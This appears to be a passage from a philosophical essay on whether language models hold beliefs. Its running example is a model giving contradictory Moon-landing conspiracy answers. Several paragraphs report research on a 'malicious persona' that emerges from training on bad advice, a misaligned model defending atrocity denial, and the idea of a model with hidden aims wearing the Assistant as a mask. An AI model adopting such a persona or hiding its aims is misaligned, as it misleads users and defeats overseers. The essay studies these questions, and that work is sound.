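Coherence requires the pattern to approximately obey logic or the laws of probability. It should give the same reading to sentences with the same meaning, and it should also work on compound sentences. Suppose the pattern gives each Moon story 0.6 but gives 0.02 to the sentence that combines them. These readings are incoherent, because two stories with probability 0.6 must have a joint probability of at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. They would suggest that the model detects the conflict only when both stories appear together. One such lapse wouldn't disqualify a pattern that was coherent elsewhere.

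Uniformity requires the same method of reading the pattern to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this partly on practical grounds, since researchers couldn't use a pattern they had to relearn for every topic. Use requires the model to rely on the pattern as one relies on a belief. In one of their examples, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

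The claim that NASA deceives the public could be one of the claims that such a pattern marks as true. A bare attitude of distrust can't meet the criteria in the same way. Its accuracy can't be scored, because there is no agreed answer about how much distrust NASA deserves. Coherence has no obvious application, because distrust has no negation or conjunction as a sentence does. And a stance specific to NASA should not carry over to other subjects. That leaves use as the only criterion the stance could meet. A stance inferred from contradictory answers could therefore be real and influential without being a belief-like representation in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

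### Believing a claim or accepting it for a purpose

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a pattern could pass all four tests and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer can accept her client's story throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, has to be fairly coherent and occurs in every subject. A probe trained on true and false statements isn't designed to tell the two apart.

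Watching how the attitude changes could distinguish belief from acceptance. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. If the imagined model goes along with the hoax while helping to write a podcast but drops it while checking a school textbook, with no new evidence, it probably only accepted the claim for the podcast. A model might also have fragmented beliefs, with different ones active in different contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes alone would reveal this either.

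They conclude that researchers should start from behaviour across many realistic settings and use internal measurements to support it. They draw on a similar argument in neuroscience, that understanding the brain requires studying behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had argued nearly the opposite, that researchers should look inside models because their behaviour is limited and their internals are fully accessible. Their argument was more persuasive when models mostly answered questions. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, many systems now combine models with memory, tools and the ability to act on a computer, so there is far more behaviour to study.

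The two approaches are compatible, since testing for use already involves changing the activations and observing what the model does. Researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence separately while recording a truth probe's output. If the output changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would support calling the stance a belief.

### Can a model's states be about the Moon?

A representationalist also has to explain how a state inside a model could be about the Moon. According to teleosemantics, an influential theory of representation, what a state represents depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to track. Some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the sediment, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. On this theory, the magnets represent the direction of safe water because their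 function is to guide the bacteria there. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacteria's magnets can misrepresent that direction.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models' training history does not make their internal states represent the world. On this account, pre-training selects for predicting text, so the resulting states represent which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical relations between tokens.

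If that is right, the contradiction in the Moon answers may not be in the model's representations. "Some people write that the landing was faked" and "some people write that the astronauts found structures" are both true. If a model represented only these facts about writers, its representations would be consistent even though its answers contradicted each other.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what training rewards does not determine how a model succeeds. Evolution rewarded humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply within teleosemantics, requiring that a state carry information about something in the world and have been selected for carrying it. Text carries such information because people who live in the world wrote it, and fine-tuning for factual accuracy can select the states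 that help a model give true answers. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) argues instead that the connection to the world belongs to the human raters and that the model has it only through them.

The Moon landing is a hard case for Coelho Mollo and Millière because the reward for answers about it presumably comes from documents and from people's or other models' judgements of accuracy. When training rewards a program for running correctly, by contrast, success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But nearly everyone alive also knows about the landing only from reports and film, so relying on other people can't by itself prevent a belief from being about the Moon. The dispute is about whether the model's own training gives its states the right function.

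Some philosophers hope to avoid the issue. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of what AI states represent that doesn't depend on their history. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers an account based on similarities between the structure of a model's states and that of the world. The account also requires the model to exploit the similarity in performing a task successfully.

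The challenge has less force against the other accounts of belief. Schwitzgebel says that a believer's causal history doesn't matter if the right dispositions are present, and interpretationists require only that attributing the belief predicts behavior well. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also defends the everyday practice of attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to models, as long as people are ready to withdraw the attributions. It advises more caution about attributing consciousness.

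### Distrust as an evaluation

The imagined model's stance may not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Someone who believes it will be sunny is mistaken if it rains, but someone who only wants sun is not. Desires can also conflict without error. A person can want to spend all of August by the sea and also want to spend all of it in the mountains, but if she believes she will do both, she is mistaken.

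An evaluation such as hostility to NASA may be unfair, but like a desire, it isn't true or false in the way that a claim about the Moon landing is. The hoax claim and the structures claim contradict each other, but both discredit NASA, so the same hostility can make a model favour each of them on different occasions without itself being contradictory.

Distrust usually involves both hostility and an expectation of being deceived, and either could produce the Moon answers. Some tests should separate them.

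| Test | If the model only believes that NASA deceives people | If the model is hostile to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse NASA of wasting money, with no suggestion of deceit | No special reason to agree | It tends to agree |
| Provide strong evidence that NASA has published everything it found | It agrees less with both Moon claims and has no reason to raise new complaints | It may drop the Moon claims but finds other faults |
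| Offer two satellite maps with the same independently measured accuracy, one of them from NASA | It has no preference | It prefers the other map |

The second test resembles the experiments in which partisans accepted unwelcome economic news and then changed their minds about who was responsible. The third test works only if the model treats the measurement of accuracy as reliable. A mixed result would not be surprising, since a model can have both the belief and the hostility.

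Internal readings could also help distinguish a belief from an evaluation. If only the model's evaluation changed, a good truth probe should give the same readings as before. Approval of the perpetrators could explain why a misaligned model would defend both denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, but approval alone would not explain why both kinds of claim scored higher on the truth probe than before.

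Calling the stance an evaluation doesn't avoid the question of whether models have minds. Friedman and Duede describe a defence of AI desires by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who list typical features of desire. Someone who wants a thing tends to act to bring it about, think it good, notice information about it, and feel pleasure when it seems to happen. Researchers could check whether a model selects unflattering facts about NASA when it summarises a neutral report. It is much less clear how they would check for pleasure. On Cappelen and Dever's approach, a system can have a desire without having all of these features, as long as it has enough of them.

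### Fitting an attitude after the fact

One objection is that a researcher can find an attitude to fit almost any answers. If the model accepts both Moon claims, the hoax and the alien structures, the researcher can say it distrusts NASA. If it accepts only the hoax, the researcher can say it distrusts NASA and is sceptical about aliens. If it accepts only the structures, it can be described as fascinated by aliens, and if it rejects both, as trusting NASA. Because every possible pair of answers can be explained this way, finding an attitude that fits is no evidence that the model has it.

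Evaluations are especially open to this objection because they rule out so little. Believing the hoax is incompatible with believing in the structures, but hostility to NASA is compatible with accepting either story, both or neither. Someone who attributes a stance therefore needs a fixed rule for how it affects answers and a test on new answers, as Smolin and Wilder had for their hidden number.

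Choosing the attitude in advance makes a lucky match much less likely. Suppose a researcher predicts ten new yes-or-no answers, each of which a guess would get right half the time. If the researcher chooses one attitude beforehand, the chance that at least nine of its predictions are right by luck is about 1 percent (11 in 1,024). If the researcher sees the answers first and picks the best of 20 attitudes with independent predictions, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is 1 − (1 − 11/1,024)²⁰, or about 19 percent.

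The predictions should also cover tasks that don't ask for an opinion of NASA, and they have to be more accurate than predictions from simpler rules, such as "the model agrees with any claim that something is being hidden." If the researcher has to add an exception for every wrong prediction, the attitude is only a summary of the answers it was supposed to explain.

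## If one model gives incompatible answers, who holds the attitude?

If one person says that the Moon landing was faked and her neighbour says that the astronauts found artificial structures there, they disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. The two claims form a contradictory attitude only if one believer holds both. With people, we can usually tell who the believer is. But two answers from a language model may come from separate conversations that share only the model's weights, and philosophers disagree about whether those answers would belong to one believer or two.

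### Candidates for the believer

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what holds the attitude. One is the model itself, as its weights define it. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever computers are used. A third is the thread, which is everything that produces one side of a conversation, even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

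The other two candidates depend on the persona. An instance-persona is a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona. A model-persona is one persona of one model across all the conversations in which it appears. The number of believers depends on which candidate we choose.

| Candidate | Same persona in two conversations | New persona partway through a conversation | New model partway through a conversation |
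|---|---|---|---|
| Model (weights) | One | One | Two |
| Virtual instance | Two | One | Two |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

A particular piece of hardware is a poor candidate, because one chip can process many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists more candidates, including a lineage and a model situated in a larger system, such as an agent with a memory file.

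### Lewis's street and railway

Even a single believer can hold contradictory beliefs without believing the contradiction. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. A street that close to east–west and a railway that close to north–south would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

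Lewis says that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different situations brought different fragments into action. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed the three together. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

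Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with inconsistent beliefs about Princeton's layout would behave. Asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. Asked on the train, he points along the tracks. Crediting him with one contradictory map would not explain this, because he never behaves as if Princeton had an impossible geometry. Egan prefers to think of the person's beliefs as an atlas, from which he uses one map at a time.

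*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a similar view from Robert Stalnaker, who holds that people miss consequences of what they already believe because their beliefs are divided into separate states. Someone may believe both premises of an argument and never use them together.

The model in the earlier example follows the hoax story when asked about film footage and the structures story when asked about lunar geology. On Lewis's account, it could have one fragment for each subject. Both fragments would include the belief that NASA deceives the public, just as both of Lewis's included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. The model would then believe in the deception whatever the subject, believe each story only on its own subject, and reject a sentence that combined the two stories.

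Researchers have to specify in advance when each fragment is active, just as they have to fix the rule for attributing any other attitude. Egan warns that a theorist who can divide fragments as finely as they like can explain any behaviour. Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation*, arguing that the word "fragment" doesn't refer to anything psychological in the cases where philosophers usually use it. If the model gives both answers to identical prompts, the subject of the prompt can't determine which fragment is active, but the reasoning the model happens to write first might.

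When Lewis noticed the conflict, his beliefs changed for good, but a model that gives up the structures claim in one conversation may accept it again in the next. Lewis's fragments belonged to one mind partly because he could bring them together in one memory, where they stayed reconciled. A model's separate conversations usually share no such memory.

### One believer per conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether quasi-agents have real minds. He identifies quasi-agents with threads. In his *Selfridge Lecture* on the subject, he draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which surgery separates employees' memories of work from their memories of home. On his view, if a model gives incompatible answers about the Moon in two conversations,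 there are two quasi-agents, and neither has contradicted itself.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers denies that the model is the believer, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. The model also doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever the user is talking to seems to learn things.

Jonathan Birch objects that even a single conversation doesn't contain a lasting believer, and he calls the apparent speaker an illusion. The model computes each token in a separate pass, and he thinks the only links between passes are the transcript and the shared weights.

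Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries much more than the transcript from one token to the next. As it processes a token, it stores lists of numbers that it uses when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, by their count, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). We can learn little about a model's psychology from the number of links, but more from what some of them contain. When Claude had to write a second line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. It ended the line with that word, so its activations had held a plan that was not yet in the transcript.

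The same example counts against threads. If the company switched models in the middle of the second line, the new model would receive the words written so far but would have to compute its own internal states from them, and might settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would contain two minds in succession. Some services route questions to different models, so two Moon answers in one chat could come from different models. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same model throughout.

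If each conversation has its own believer, the contradiction disappears, but we still have to explain why the believers have similar views. Suppose a model accepts each Moon claim in 80 percent of conversations. Many short-lived believers then share a suspicion of NASA, and the reason must lie in the weights or in the prompts.

### Roles and recurring personas

Another possibility is that nobody believes either claim. Beckmann and Butlin describe an account, associated with Murray Shanahan and others, on which a model can role-play a vast range of characters but has no character of its own. The two Moon answers would then belong to two different characters, each of which would exist only while the model was playing it.

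Some characters return without anyone asking for them, which is a problem for this account. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports advice push models in very similar internal directions, towards the same malicious persona. Once a conversation has brought out that persona, it is hard to steer the model back. A persona that the model adopts so readily, with the same values each time, looks more like a lasting feature of the model than an improvised role.

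In the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one character, called the Assistant, which makes that character the natural holder of beliefs. The account leaves open whether anything else is at work. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model could have its own aims and play the Assistant as a mask, or it could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the first case, the Assistant's beliefs may be a poor guide to why the model accepts the Moon claims.

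Treating the Assistant as a character also makes its contradictions harder to interpret. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in another. Readers blame Doyle rather than conclude that Watson had contradictory beliefs about the wound. Two incompatible answers from the Assistant could likewise be a mistake in how the model writes the character.

Alternatively, the model may have no single settled version of the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe training as evidence that makes some hypotheses about the Assistant more likely and others less. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names makes it more likely to write the Assistant as someone living in the 19th century. A model that gave some weight to the hypothesis that the Assistant is conspiracy-minded might write a slightly different Assistant in each conversation.

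Beckmann and Butlin suggest a way to decide when two conversations contain the same persona. They cite a study in which researchers recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles, such as librarian and demon. Four directions in activation space accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, though the same share took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin propose that models tend to settle into a few separate regions of this space, and that each region is a persona. Their candidates are the assistant, the malicious persona and "Aura", a persona that says it is conscious.

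In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, researchers took a conversation in which the persona Aura had emerged and edited the activations stored for the model's earlier replies, leaving the transcript unchanged. The edit moved the activations about 15 percent along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. The persona therefore seems to persist partly through stored activations, not just through the text of the earlier replies.

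If personas are the believers, there are two ways to count them. On the instance-persona view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains one mind and then another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as the same man, and he kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything the model stored under the old one, so it would begin already connected to another mind's thoughts.

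On the model-persona view, Aura is a single mind wherever it appears, and it could easily hold contradictory beliefs. For example, one user might tell it about a recent event while another tells it something incompatible. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences account for it in both cases. That explanation works less well for the Moon answers if neither user has given the model any information, because the only different "experience" would then be the model's own sampled text.

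Defenders of the view must also explain how conversations that share no memory can belong to one mind. The view depends on personas having real boundaries, and the evidence for these comes from a few candidate regions, mostly in open models smaller than the leading ones. If personas blend gradually into one another, there is no fact about whether two conversations contain the same Aura.

### The branching experiment

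Smolin and Wilder tested how far a model's degrees of belief depend on the reasoning it happens to write. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases from each of their three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science). For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the fact was. Smolin and Wilder then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain.

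About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. Suppose the average answer for one patient varies from one piece of reasoning to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers that follow the same piece also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variances add, so the reasoning accounts for 10² / (10² + 10²), or half, of the total variance.

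In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They used some of the answers to infer the hidden degree of belief and predict the rest. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value.

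The two findings are compatible because the first leaves out differences between cases. If the average answers for different patients have a standard deviation of 20 points, the total variance in the example is 400 + 100 + 100 = 600. Two answers about the same patient would then correlate at 500/600, or 0.83, if they shared the reasoning, and at 400/600, or 0.67, if they didn't. A researcher could therefore use one branch's answer about a patient to predict the others fairly well, but not perfectly.

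Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute different beliefs to different instances of one model. The result doesn't show that these instances are different believers, because a person who thinks through a hard case on two separate days may also reach two conclusions. The similarity between branches need not come from a belief stored in the weights, since every branch had the same patient's profile as input. The experiment also didn't include questions about incompatible claims, and estimates of 40 percent from one branch and 60 percent from another fall short of a contradiction.

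### Asking about both claims together

If both Moon questions are asked in one conversation, and neither the model nor the persona changes, both answers belong to the same holder on most of these views. However, the model's first answer is then in its context when it gives the second. If it accepts the hoax claim and then rejects the structures claim, it may have compared the two stories, or it may just be keeping its reply consistent with its first answer.

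Reversing the order helps separate these explanations. A model that keeps whichever claim came first is probably following its own transcript. A model that ends up with the hoax claim in both orders favors that story, even if it accepts both when asked separately.

Branching lets researchers test a model without either answer influencing the other. They could have the model reason about how open NASA has been with the public, without mentioning either claim, and then ask about the hoax in one continuation and the structures in another. If the model accepts each claim 40 percent of the time over many conversations, two quite different patterns could produce that figure.

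| What the reasoning does | Accepts both, after separate reasoning | Accepts both, after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time it makes the model suspicious (70% acceptance of each claim), and half the time trusting (10%) | 16% | 25% |
| Half the time it favours the hoax (70% against 10% for the structures), and half the time the reverse | 16% | 7% |

In the first pattern, a suspicious line of reasoning makes the model more likely to accept each story, as a shared distrust of NASA would. In the second, each line of reasoning favours one story, and most of the contradictions arise between branches. Asking the questions only in unrelated conversations would give 16 percent for both patterns and hide the difference.

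A contradiction within one conversation would be harder to attribute to separate believers, but fragments could still explain some cases. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a chess player plays expertly while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice about strategy. The player uses one set of beliefs to choose his moves and another to talk, both at the same time. A model could similarly tell a user that nobody has walked on the Moon while using the real landing sites in a map it is drawing for the same user.
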